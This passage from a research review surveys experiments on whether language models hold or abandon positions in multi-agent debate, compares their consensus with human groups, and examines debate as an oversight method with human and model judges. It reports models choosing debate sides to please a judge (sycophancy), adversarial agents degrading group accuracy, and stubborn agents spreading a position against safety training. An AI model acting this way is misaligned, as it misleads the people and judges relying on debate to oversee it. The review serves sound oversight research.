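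Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3 and from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1. When the models disagreed at first, debate turned wrong answers into right ones far more often than the reverse. DeepSeek-R1 conceded more easily, but Qwen3 also corrected many of its own mistakes. Only 148 debates ended without agreement.

This is good evidence that models can follow an argument without a majority behind it, though several features of the design favored this result. Because the questions were yes-or-no and the two models disagreed, a model with the wrong answer always faced an opponent with the right one. Vamosi and Forkert also did not include a control in which a model reconsidered its answer alone.

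Models were also more likely to change their answer when their opponent reported higher confidence. Confidence was a poor guide to correctness, because the models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Vamosi and Forkert could not tell whether models changed their answers because the confident critiques were better argued or because of the confidence number itself.

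Some rounds contained hardly any argument to follow. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 100 characters or fewer in 22.6% of its debate replies, sometimes just "yes" or "no". Its hidden reasoning was about as long as Qwen3's, but the opponent never saw it.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate can make groups of models less accurate. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared a majority vote on the models' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and in four on school mathematics. The largest drop was on MMLU, where the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40.0% to 28.0%.

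Many of the other differences were small, and all three models are older and weaker than the pair in *CRAwDAD*. Mistral-7B on its own answered only 34.0% of the MMLU questions correctly, so its peers often had to resist wrong answers. Even a single persuasive adversary can lower a group's accuracy. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* that a deciding model did worse with more adversaries, more capable peers and longer arguments.

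### Juries that never reached a verdict

Some groups have the opposite problem and never agree. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) re-created the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man of murder. Twelve copies of GPT-4o or Llama-4-Scout played the jurors, and each received a character description and the evidence. They voted every twelve turns. A run ended when the vote was unanimous or when three votes in a row brought no change.

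Of 18 runs, 17 ended without a verdict. GPT-4o's juries averaged about one vote change per run. Llama-4-Scout's averaged 2.0 in the standard version and 3.3 when the character descriptions omitted a starting vote. The only verdict, an acquittal, came in one of these runs.

Ersoz attributes the difference to training on human feedback, which he thinks was more intensive for GPT-4o and made it rigid. A comparison of two models cannot establish this, because they differ in many other ways and OpenAI has not disclosed the details of GPT-4o's training. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o changed nearly half of its answers after seeing its peers' answers, so it is not generally rigid.

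The roles made a unanimous verdict unlikely. The lone dissenter is described as "unshakeable" in his commitment to justice and one of his opponents as absolutely certain of the defendant's guilt, so one of them would have to act out of character for the jury to agree.

The result is also weaker evidence about conformity than it seems. In the standard version, eleven jurors began by voting guilty, so most could stay in the majority without changing their votes. Strong conformists would have behaved the same way, as long as the dissenter held out. The film is also fiction, and Ersoz had no human juries for comparison, so the experiment can't show that models are harder to persuade than people.

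### Answering at the same time or in turn

The same model can keep its answer or adopt another model's, depending on when it sees the other answers. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models choose among five verdicts on who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum, selected because the forum's users disagreed about them. In parallel debates, both models answered at once, then read each other's reasons and answered again, for up to four rounds. In sequential debates, the second model read the first model's verdict before giving its own.

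| Parallel debate | Share of disputes in which each model changed its first verdict | No agreement after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% |

GPT-4.1 looks almost immovable here, but in the sequential debates it seems to have moved towards Claude's verdict when it answered second. When the two models answered independently, they agreed in the first round on 66.1% of disputes. They agreed on nearly 90% when Claude went first, but on only about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first, so Claude, if anything, moved away from GPT-4.1's verdict.

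Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that separates inertia, a model's tendency to repeat its own previous verdict, from conformity, its tendency to adopt verdicts that others have given. The odds of GPT-4.1 giving a verdict were 8.31 times as high if it had given that verdict in the previous round, and 9.20 times as high if another model had given it earlier in the same round. Either effect would raise a verdict's probability from 50% to about 90%. If another model had given the verdict in a previous round, the odds were only 1.30 times as high.

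These numbers explain the contrast. In a parallel debate, GPT-4.1 had already given its own verdict when it read its peer's, and its own influenced it more. When it spoke second in a sequential debate, it had no earlier verdict to keep. Deutsch and Gerard found something similar in people, who conformed far less if they had written down an answer before seeing anyone else's.

The order effect does not hold for every model. Claude's verdicts showed almost no conformity within a round (1.03), while Gemini's showed a good deal (5.21). The study can't show which order produces better judgements, because the disputes have no agreed answers. It does show that testing under only one protocol can give a misleading picture of how firmly a model holds its positions.

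### Averaging and anchoring

Two formulas from research on human opinion show how the same starting views can lead to either agreement or deadlock. In the averaging model, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of the group's current opinions:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xⱼ(t) is member j's opinion in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that member i gives it. The weights add up to 1. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added an anchor, which pulls each member back towards their first opinion:

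xᵢ(t + 1) = λ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λ) xᵢ(0)

Suppose one agent gives an answer a probability of 0.9 and two peers each give it 0.2. With equal weights, the average is (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.43. If half of the weight goes to each agent's anchor, which is its own initial probability, the first agent moves to 0.5 × 0.43 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.67, and each peer moves to 0.32.

| | Start | After one round | After any later round |
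|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging: agent | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Averaging: each peer | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Half weight on anchor: agent | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Half weight on anchor: each peer | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

If each member accepts the answer when its probability is above 0.5, averaging makes the agent change its answer immediately, and the group becomes unanimous. With the anchor, all members move towards the others but none changes its answer, and more rounds do not alter this. In this example, the agent keeps its answer if the anchor has more than one seventh of the weight.

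Neither formula accounts for who is right or what reasons anyone gives. Both also keep every opinion within the range of the starting opinions, here between 0.2 and 0.9. A real discussion could move opinions outside that range, because members who are each fairly confident for different reasons might, after sharing them, become more confident than any of them was at the start.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tested whether the answers of a group of models stay within the range of their starting values. Three copies of a model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms and reported a probability for each candidate. In each of five further rounds, each copy saw its own last answer and one neighbour's. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above any copy's starting value.

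The probability of the correct diagnosis rose more than 0.10 above its starting range in 77% of runs with Llama, 27% with gpt-oss-20b and 23% with Qwen3-32B. With a threshold of 0.02, the share was about 75% for all three, so the difference between the models depends on the threshold.

To explain these rises, Pokharel and Dantu add a hidden anchor, an unstated opinion that keeps influencing the model's answers. With Llama, this version predicted new runs much better than the two older formulas. With Qwen3 it did no better on average, and with gpt-oss it did worse.

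The hidden anchor is a fitted number, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not shown it corresponds to anything inside the model. Every copy always saw a neighbour's answer, so the rise may simply come from Llama reconsidering its own answer several times. The extra movement also did not make Llama more accurate. Its groups ended on the correct diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

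### When groups yield and when they deadlock

The two older formulas suggest that models should yield when they give peers' answers more weight, and reach deadlock when the anchor is stronger. Uncertainty, a plausible alternative and the lack of an earlier answer all seem to increase that weight. An assigned character or an earlier commitment seems to strengthen the anchor.

Instructions can affect how often models change their positions, but not in every model. When Ersoz told the jurors to weigh all the evidence and not cling to their first instinct, Llama-4-Scout's average rose from 2.0 to 6.0 vote changes per run, while GPT-4o's stayed at 1.0. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that models told to convince their opponent changed their verdicts less often and agreed less often.

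Models that change their verdicts more often do not necessarily agree more often, however. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen's instructions gave consensus the same importance as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often but agreed no more often. Llama 3.1 8B changed its first verdict in 45% of disputes, more than any other model, yet 28–31% of its debates ended without agreement. Two models that answer in parallel can swap positions and still disagree, so a deadlock doesn't necessarily mean that the models kept their original verdicts.

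Yielding can also leave a group stuck on a bad answer. Dolan describes simulations in which a few agents stubbornly supported a position that conflicted with the other models' safety training. The rest of the group adopted it and kept it after the researchers removed the stubborn agents, because each remaining agent saw a majority in favour.

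## Do groups of models deliberate as human groups do?

Groups of models usually end in closer agreement than human groups that start from the same answers. Shao made the most direct comparison, using models to replay human discussions of the Wason card task. The models agreed far more often than the people had, and in one version most groups of models agreed on a wrong answer. Studies of opinion and policy questions also mostly found more agreement among models than among people, but the result depends on the question and the model.

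### Replaying human discussions

The human discussions come from *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021), in which each participant chose cards alone, discussed the task in a group chat and then chose again. The researchers asked participants to look for the best solution together but let them resubmit their first answer. Paid participants received $2, plus $1 if their answer was right, so they had no financial reason to agree.

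Shao replayed 100 of these groups with a model agent in place of each participant. Each agent received the rule, the four cards and, as its starting answer, the one its participant had given alone. It did not receive the correct answer or anyone else's choice. In each round, an agent could send a short message or pass. Shao then collected a final answer from every agent.

The assigned answers matter because current models solve the Wason task far more often than people do. If the agents had worked out their own first answers, most groups would have started with the solution and had little to discuss.

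In the main experiment, every agent was a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in either chat or reasoning mode. Shao told the agents to reason from their starting answers and defend them, and repeated those answers in the prompt at every turn. Shao registered the plan in advance and used the other 400 DeliData groups to choose the settings.

### How often people and models agreed

A group reaches full consensus if all its members give the same final answer. The human groups' consensus rate ranges from 24% to 57%, depending on how researchers count people who never posted. The highest figure excludes these silent members, and the lowest uses DeliData's tracker, which carries each person's last recorded choice forward to the end. If three members of a group of four agree on a new answer and the fourth never posts or updates their choice, the tracker shows no consensus, although everyone who took part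 in the discussion agreed.

Karadzhov and colleagues count 1,579 participants in the collection, while Shao counts 1,974. The original count probably leaves out people who never posted, since it is a fifth lower than Shao's and about a fifth of the people in Shao's sample never posted.

Although agents could pass, only 0.2% of them stayed silent throughout. The fairest comparison therefore covers the 45 groups in which every person posted.

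| Participants | Full consensus in the 45 groups |
|---|---|
| People | 51.1% |
| Models in chat mode | 85.2% |
| Models in reasoning mode | 95.6% |

The gap was 34.1 percentage points for chat mode (95% confidence interval 19.3 to 48.9) and 44.4 for reasoning mode (29.6 to 59.3). With the tracker and all 100 groups, the gaps were 62.0 and 72.0 points, so silence and how it was scored seem to explain much of the raw difference.

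Shao adopted the 45-group comparison after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned test. These groups were also smaller, averaging 3.2 members compared with 4.4 in the others. However, the gaps were almost the same (34.0 and 43.9 points) when human consensus was measured from the answers people actually submitted, which showed consensus in 52.0% of 98 groups. Shao normally stopped a discussion once the agents had settled on an answer, which could also have caused the gaps, but consensus was no lower when every discussion ran to its full length.

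Some people in the human groups may have kept their own answers without openly objecting to anyone else's. Karadzhov and colleagues' annotators labelled only 111 of 14,003 messages as disagreement, compared with 2,048 as agreement. But the disagreement count leaves out some objections, because the annotators labelled any message that gave reasons as "reasoning", even if it argued against someone.

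### Agreement on wrong answers

The Wason task and its solution probably appear in the models' training text, so Shao also ran a disguised version that kept the logic but replaced the letters and numbers with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle".

| Groups | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People (tracker) | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Chat mode | 54.0% | 32.0% |
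| Reasoning mode | 84.0% | 12.0% |
| Chat mode, disguised task | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Reasoning mode, disguised task | 24.7% | 74.0% |

In reasoning mode, groups of models agreed about as often on the disguised task as on the original. But when they were unanimous, they were wrong about one time in eight on the original task and three times in four on the disguised one. Among people, slightly more than half of the unanimous groups were wrong.

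The fall in accuracy suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models recognised the original puzzle. The disguised rule is also less natural, and the words have associations that could have drawn several agents to the same wrong cards. Two name trees, for example, and two name sources of light.

Agents also became more accurate than the people they replaced. On the original task, individual accuracy rose from 11% to 33% among people, to 58% among agents in chat mode and to 85% among agents in reasoning mode. In chat mode, 60.7% of agent groups improved, and in reasoning mode 85.3% did, compared with 41% of human groups. With partial credit, the gap between chat mode and people is narrower, at 86% against 77%.

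### Agreement without influence

A group can agree because its members persuade one another or because each reaches the same answer alone. To tell these apart, Shao ran a no-peer control for a whole group, repeating the original task with the other agents' messages hidden from each agent.

| | Peers hidden | Peers visible |
|---|---|---|
| Chat mode: agreed on the right answer | 26.3% | 55.0% |
| Chat mode: agreed on a wrong answer | 4.7% | 32.0% |
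| **Chat mode: full consensus** | **31.0%** | **87.0%** |
| Reasoning mode: agreed on the right answer | 91.0% | 88.3% |
| Reasoning mode: agreed on a wrong answer | 0% | 11.7% |
| **Reasoning mode: full consensus** | **91.0%** | **100.0%** |

In reasoning mode, 91% of groups agreed although their members never saw one another's messages. Agreement this frequent doesn't require influence, because if each of four agents has a 98% chance of solving the puzzle alone, all four will give the right answer about 92% of the time. The reasoning agents' large gain in accuracy didn't require discussion either. Seeing one another's messages made the groups unanimous, but slightly fewer groups were right.

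Peer messages had much more influence in chat mode. They doubled the share of groups that agreed on the right answer and raised the share that agreed on a wrong one almost sevenfold. Conformity and good arguments may each explain some of this.

Shao also looked at the direction of the changes. In reasoning mode, 85.6% of changes were towards the right answer and 37.5% towards the current majority, compared with 54.8% and 40.5% in chat mode. A change can belong to both categories when the majority is right, so these figures can't show whether an agent followed an argument or the majority.

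Shao didn't hide the peers' messages in the disguised task, so it is unclear whether, in the 74.0% of reasoning groups that agreed on a wrong answer, the members made the same mistake from the start or persuaded one another of it.

Similar habits can also produce agreement in groups that include people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and AI agents play a game in which pairs developed shared ways of describing things. The agents' expressions were similar from the start because of what the researchers call a shared linguistic prior, and they changed relatively little between rounds. Groups made up mostly of agents settled strongly on the agents' conventions. People at first resisted expressions from partners they took to be AI, but gradually accepted them.

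### Why the starting answers did not hold

Only 34.6% of agents in chat mode and 17.1% in reasoning mode kept the answers that Shao had assigned them. By the second round, the agents in 76.0% of reasoning groups and 26.7% of chat groups had already all agreed on one answer at least once.

If the agents were simply losing track of their starting answers, reminders should have helped. Shao compared three sets of instructions.

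| Instructions | Chat mode consensus | Reasoning mode consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Starting answer only | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| Also told to reason from it and defend it | 81.7% | 96.0% |
| Also reminded of it at every turn | 86.0% | 96.0% |

Telling agents to defend their answers reduced consensus, especially in chat mode, but reminding them of their starting answers did not reduce it further. Forgetting is therefore a poor explanation for the extra agreement. Every agent received its starting answer at least once, so this result covers only the effect of repeating it.

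Another possibility is that the agents had answers but no reasons for them. A person who chose E and 4 had presumably thought about the rule, while the agent that replaced them received only the choice. In Huang and Zhang's experiments, models were less likely to abandon a planted answer if it came with a paragraph of reasons. Shao didn't test whether adding the participants' reasons would have made the agents less likely to change their answers.

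### What one puzzle and one model can support

Shao's results are good evidence that copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash are a poor substitute for people in discussions of this puzzle. They don't show that models in general are more conformist than people, because much of the agreement in reasoning mode appeared without any contact between agents. The difference between the modes also can't be attributed to reasoning alone, since the two services may differ in other settings.

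A second model, Qwen3-14B, reached consensus in 65.7% of the same 100 groups, compared with 24.0% for people under the tracker. Most of its unanimous groups were wrong, and only 37.7% of its groups improved, slightly fewer than among people. So both models reached consensus more often than people, but only the first model's groups improved more often. Shao didn't calculate the fairer 45-group comparison for Qwen, so its 41.7-point gap still partly reflects silent people.

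All the groups consisted of copies of one model. People differ in what they know and how they reason, while copies differ mainly in the answers and messages they receive. A peer debate between different models might preserve more disagreement, but this experiment can't show how much.

There is little other evidence from reasoning tasks. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Tak and co-workers in which groups of models converged earlier than human groups. *To Mask or to Mirror* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) compared 748 people with matched groups from four model families in an exercise called Lost at Sea, where each group elected a leader. Some models reproduced the people's biases, while others hid them and tried to compensate. As Shao points out, that study did not simulate the discussions themselves, so it is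 more relevant to the choice of model than to deliberation.

### Questions without a right answer

In a small second study by Shao, twenty students in Japan discussed the ethics of AI-assisted hiring in five groups. Eight had job-hunting experience and twelve did not. On five rating questions, the distance between the average opinions of these two sets of students fell from 2.59 before they read about the topic to 0.60 after the discussion.

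Agents that started from the students' opinions closed only about a third as much of this distance as the students did. Some of the students' movement came from the reading, which they did before the point where the agents started. Counting only movement after that point, the agents closed 24% as much. Reminding the agents of their starting opinions made them move more.

With 20 students and one run per set of instructions, any of these differences could be due to chance. The measure also differs, because two sets of students can have similar averages while individuals disagree. Shao also processed the students' text with a local model, so the model may have changed along with the task.

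Shao suggests that models may agree too much when a question has a right answer and too little when it doesn't. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, provides evidence against this as a general rule. It recorded discussions by 697 groups of four people on statements such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Each person privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6, chatted with each of the other three members in turn and then gave a final private rating.

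The researchers then replaced each person with a model that received the person's demographic details, first opinion, reasons for that opinion and first public post. The models continued the discussion among themselves. The table shows the change in the standard deviation of private opinions within a group. A more negative number means the members' opinions moved closer together.

| Participants | Change in spread | After training on human discussions |
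|---|---|---|
| People | −0.10 | not applicable |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.48 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −0.58 | −0.08 |

All three models converged at least three times as much as people did. The models had received the people's reasons as well as their opinions, so a lack of reasons can't fully explain why models converge. In one discussion, a person who distrusted mainstream news kept criticising it to the end. The Llama model that replaced this person wrote of "a change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

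Further training on human discussions removed most of the excess convergence, so it isn't a fixed property of these models. However, the three models are small, and some of the statements concern facts, such as whether the United States has the highest federal income tax rate of any Western country. The excess was also less consistent in public posts. The original Llama model's posts converged about as much as people's did on topics absent from the training discussions.

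Chuang and colleagues also found that models moved further towards their first partner's opinion than people did. They fitted an averaging formula like DeGroot's to the human data, and it gave about 92% of the weight to a person's own previous private opinion and 8% to their partner's public one. The formula is crude, since it uses the first partner in all three rounds, but it suggests that people hold strongly to their private opinions.

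Removing the first opinion and first post from the prompt roughly doubled convergence for another model, GPT-4o mini. The spread of its private opinions changed by −0.59 without them, compared with −0.32 with them. This is compatible with Shao's result on reminders. Having a starting position in the prompt at all may make a model firmer, while repeating it adds little.

### Tasks that divide models and tasks that unite them

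Foreign-policy experiments by Zhu and colleagues show that the same model can disagree more than people on one task and less on another. The researchers used GPT-4o agents to replay human advisory groups, keeping each group's size, roles and version of the scenario. The agents matched the human participants less closely than in Shao's study, because each received a profile from the original survey but not that of the person it replaced, and none received a starting answer.

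In some groups, one member led the group and made the final decision. The table shows how much the members' final answers varied in those groups, on a scale where a unanimous group scores 0 and a group of four split three to one between two options scores 0.25.

| Task | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a safe or a risky response to an epidemic | 0.142 | 0.178 |
| Judge whether a military incident was deliberate | 0.036 | 0.015 |
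| Judge a proposal that may come from an adversary | 0.042 | 0.012 |

Groups without a leader showed the same pattern, but that comparison is less clear because people who thought their group was unanimous reported its decision instead of their own view. Because some of the agents' answers were missing or ambiguous, the researchers could use only 77 of 274 eligible pairs of groups with a leader on the military task, and the groups they left out might have disagreed more.

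Disagreement within the groups was also hard to infer from their average behaviour. In five of six comparisons, changes to the scenarios moved the decisions of human and model groups in the same direction, even though the two kinds of group differed in how much their members disagreed.

Selected transcripts suggest why the tasks differed. In the epidemic task, the agents' profiles gave them different attitudes to risk, which they defended throughout the discussion. In the military task, agent after agent pointed to the phrase "without further information" in the scenario and concluded that it was too early to assume hostile intent. They may have needed little persuasion to agree because they read the phrase the same way. Zhu and colleagues compared only the answers that members gave after the discussion, so they can't tell how much the members already agreed when it began.

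## Do debaters and judges hold their positions in debates run for oversight?

Debaters in judged debates mostly keep to their assigned side because they are instructed not to concede. Judges can change their answers, and people who read short debates about unfamiliar technologies corrected about a third of their wrong answers and gave up about a tenth of their right ones. Results for model judges range from clear gains to large losses, depending on the judge's prior knowledge and whether it checks the debaters' claims.

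### Which side debaters choose

Most experiments assign each debater a side, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let models choose their own in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They first posed 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each question five times, then reworded it, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's usual answer stayed the same.

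Before choosing a side, each of four models read a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's usual answer. In one case, a model that usually put duty above retribution read that the judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. All four models often chose the side the judge would favour. Without a description, they rarely departed from their usual answer.

The researchers call this sycophancy, but the models were asked to persuade this particular judge, and a lawyer might make the same choice without changing their view. The result matters more for open debates, where a debater is supposed to argue for its own answer. If the choice depends on what the judge is likely to think, the judge learns less from it about which answer is right.

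Having an opponent did not reliably keep models from changing sides. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed sides more often in consultancy than in debate, but the two OpenAI models did so more often in debate.

Every model won more often when it argued for its usual answer. Carro and colleagues (2025) see this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own views could also explain it. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whichever models were arguing. If it shared the debaters' usual view of a dilemma, a debater defending that view had an advantage regardless of its arguments. The researchers did not record the judge's own answers, so they can't rule this out.

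Argument quality doesn't explain the wins either. When GPT-5-chat compared arguments that a single model had written for both sides, it generally rated the arguments against that model's usual answer as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence and more attacks on the opponent.

### Confidence that rises on both sides

A debater can recognise that it is losing while still defending its side. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested this in three-round policy debates among ten models. After each of its speeches, a model privately bet on its chance of winning, from 0 to 100.

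| Debaters | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies, told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with a bet of at least 75 that they would win, although their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%. Bets rose even when a model debated an identical copy of itself and neither side had reason to expect an advantage.

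The timing of the bets may have contributed to the rise in confidence. A model placed each bet after writing its own latest speech but before reading its opponent's, so the latest speech it had seen was always its own. A well-calibrated debater would allow for the coming reply, and prompting helped models do so. When models were instructed to consider why their opponent might win, the average bet rose by only 3.1 points over the debate.

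These bets were on who would win, not on whether the motions were true, so they don't show that the models became more convinced of the motions. They do show that a judge should ignore how confident a debater sounds. That may be hard for a model, since the models in *CRAwDAD* changed their answers more readily when an opponent reported high confidence.

Prasad and Nguyen also used a jury of models to try to determine who had actually won. The judges disagreed with each other, and the same judge sometimes gave different verdicts on an identical debate.

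### People as judges

Carro and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair, with three turns of up to 100 words each. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the country funded exploratory research and then decided that such flights were not viable.

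Each pair corresponds to two general beliefs, in this case that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The human participants reported which general belief they held, chose a statement, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and then chose again. The researchers recorded people's existing beliefs rather than trying to create them. Where necessary, they removed responses at random to balance the two groups.

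| Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the study's percentages. Debate's advantage came from overturning fewer right answers, 11% compared with 44% in consultancy. Consultancy corrected at least as large a share of the wrong answers as debate did.

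The experiment had no control group in which people answered twice without a debate. People who are guessing may change their answers at random, which would move a group that starts at 41.3% accuracy towards 50%. But random changes should affect right and wrong answers about equally, and after debate people corrected wrong answers at three times the rate they abandoned right ones. Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain, because the two groups started at different levels of accuracy and each had fewer than 100 people.

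People who began with a false general belief improved the most, from 20.0% to 44.4% accuracy, but still did worse than chance. Those with a true belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Consultancy raised people's confidence by 16 points and debate raised it by 10, but consultancy did not make people more accurate.

After the debate, the researchers also asked some participants about a different statement on the same technology. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original statement before the debate. They take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

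Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a subject on which people have stronger views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and the judges could question them.

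Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Among people with mainstream beliefs, the two protocols corrected almost the same share of wrong answers (43% and 42%), but debate overturned 13% of right answers while consultancy overturned 36%. As in the study of technology debates, an opponent helped people mainly by keeping them from abandoning answers that were already right.

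Consultancy did worst when the consultant argued for a false answer and the judge had started with the true one. Only 49.3% of these judges kept their answer. Sceptics kept theirs more often (60.9%) than people with mainstream beliefs (39.5%). For sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was not significant. Their reluctance to accept the consultant's word may have protected them.

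### Models as judges

Carro and colleagues (2026) gave the same technology debates to model judges. The table covers five judges that were not told what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 6% | 63% |
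| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 6% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 10% | 18% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain is statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall is not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.068). Claude Sonnet 4 also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, and that fall is statistically significant.

Claude Sonnet 4 switched from right to wrong answers at the same rate as the human judges, but its accuracy fell while theirs rose, partly because it started with many more right answers to lose. To break even, it had to correct its errors at almost six times the rate at which it lost right answers, compared with 0.7 times for the human judges. It was also worse than they were at correcting errors, which contributed to its fall in accuracy.

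Three small open models did much worse. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, from 74.4% to 62.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 68.2% to 58.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Only Gemma's fall was significant. Most of the decline came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%.

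These judges did change their answers after reading a debate, but often because of the order of the arguments rather than their content. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such order effect. In the 2025 study's sequential debates, by contrast, the judge favoured the second speaker, who could reply to the first speaker's latest argument. Experimenters therefore need to present simultaneous arguments in both orders, and a judge's average accuracy across the two orders can hide large errors in each.

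### Judges with assigned false beliefs

The models initially gave too few wrong answers to show how well debate corrects mistaken judges. Carro and colleagues (2026) therefore gave each judge a general belief, true for half of the judges and false for the other half. They put it in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, and told the judge to respond authentically from that perspective. In a later prompt, the researchers told the judges to decide only from this belief and the debate, not their general knowledge, but allowed them to revise their judgement if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

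| Judge | True belief: before and after debate | False belief: before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (own beliefs) | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |

GPT-5.2 had been one of the best judges when it had no assigned belief. When assigned a false belief, it gave up 28 of the 33 right answers it started with. It was probably playing the role it had been given, since the same debates had helped it find the truth before and are unlikely to have now convinced it of falsehoods.

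Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue consistently from one of the two general beliefs, which would have helped a judge see which statement fit its assigned belief. That would explain why GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved towards the true answer when they were assigned a true belief and away from it when they were assigned a false one. The researchers acknowledge that the judges may have found the instructions contradictory, and that some of the results may reflect how models follow instructions.

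Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% for judges with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% for those with a false one. Since the consultant argued for the wrong statement half the time, the model seems to have deferred to the only advocate it heard.

With the open models, the researchers also tried to create beliefs without stating them. They recorded a model's activations while it answered questions as a character likely to hold the belief, such as a sceptic with a lifelong fear of flying. They then kept the activations in eight layers from falling below a threshold in that character's direction. With this method alone, Llama's and Qwen's answers matched the intended false belief in only 34–37% of cases. Prompts worked better, but debate did not significantly help these judges with any of the methods.

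An assigned belief also made judges' confidence misleading. Judges were 4 to 13 points more confident in answers that agreed with their assigned belief than in answers that did not. A judge with a false belief was therefore less confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. Human judges, however, were right more often when they were confident. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of all answers after debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of answers given with a confidence of at least 75.

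### Panels, votes and forced consensus

A panel might correct the errors of a single judge. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven model judges. They gave a bare majority of the judges the true belief in half of the panels and the false belief in the other half. Each judge read the debate and answered alone. In the deliberating panels, the judges then exchanged arguments over three rounds.

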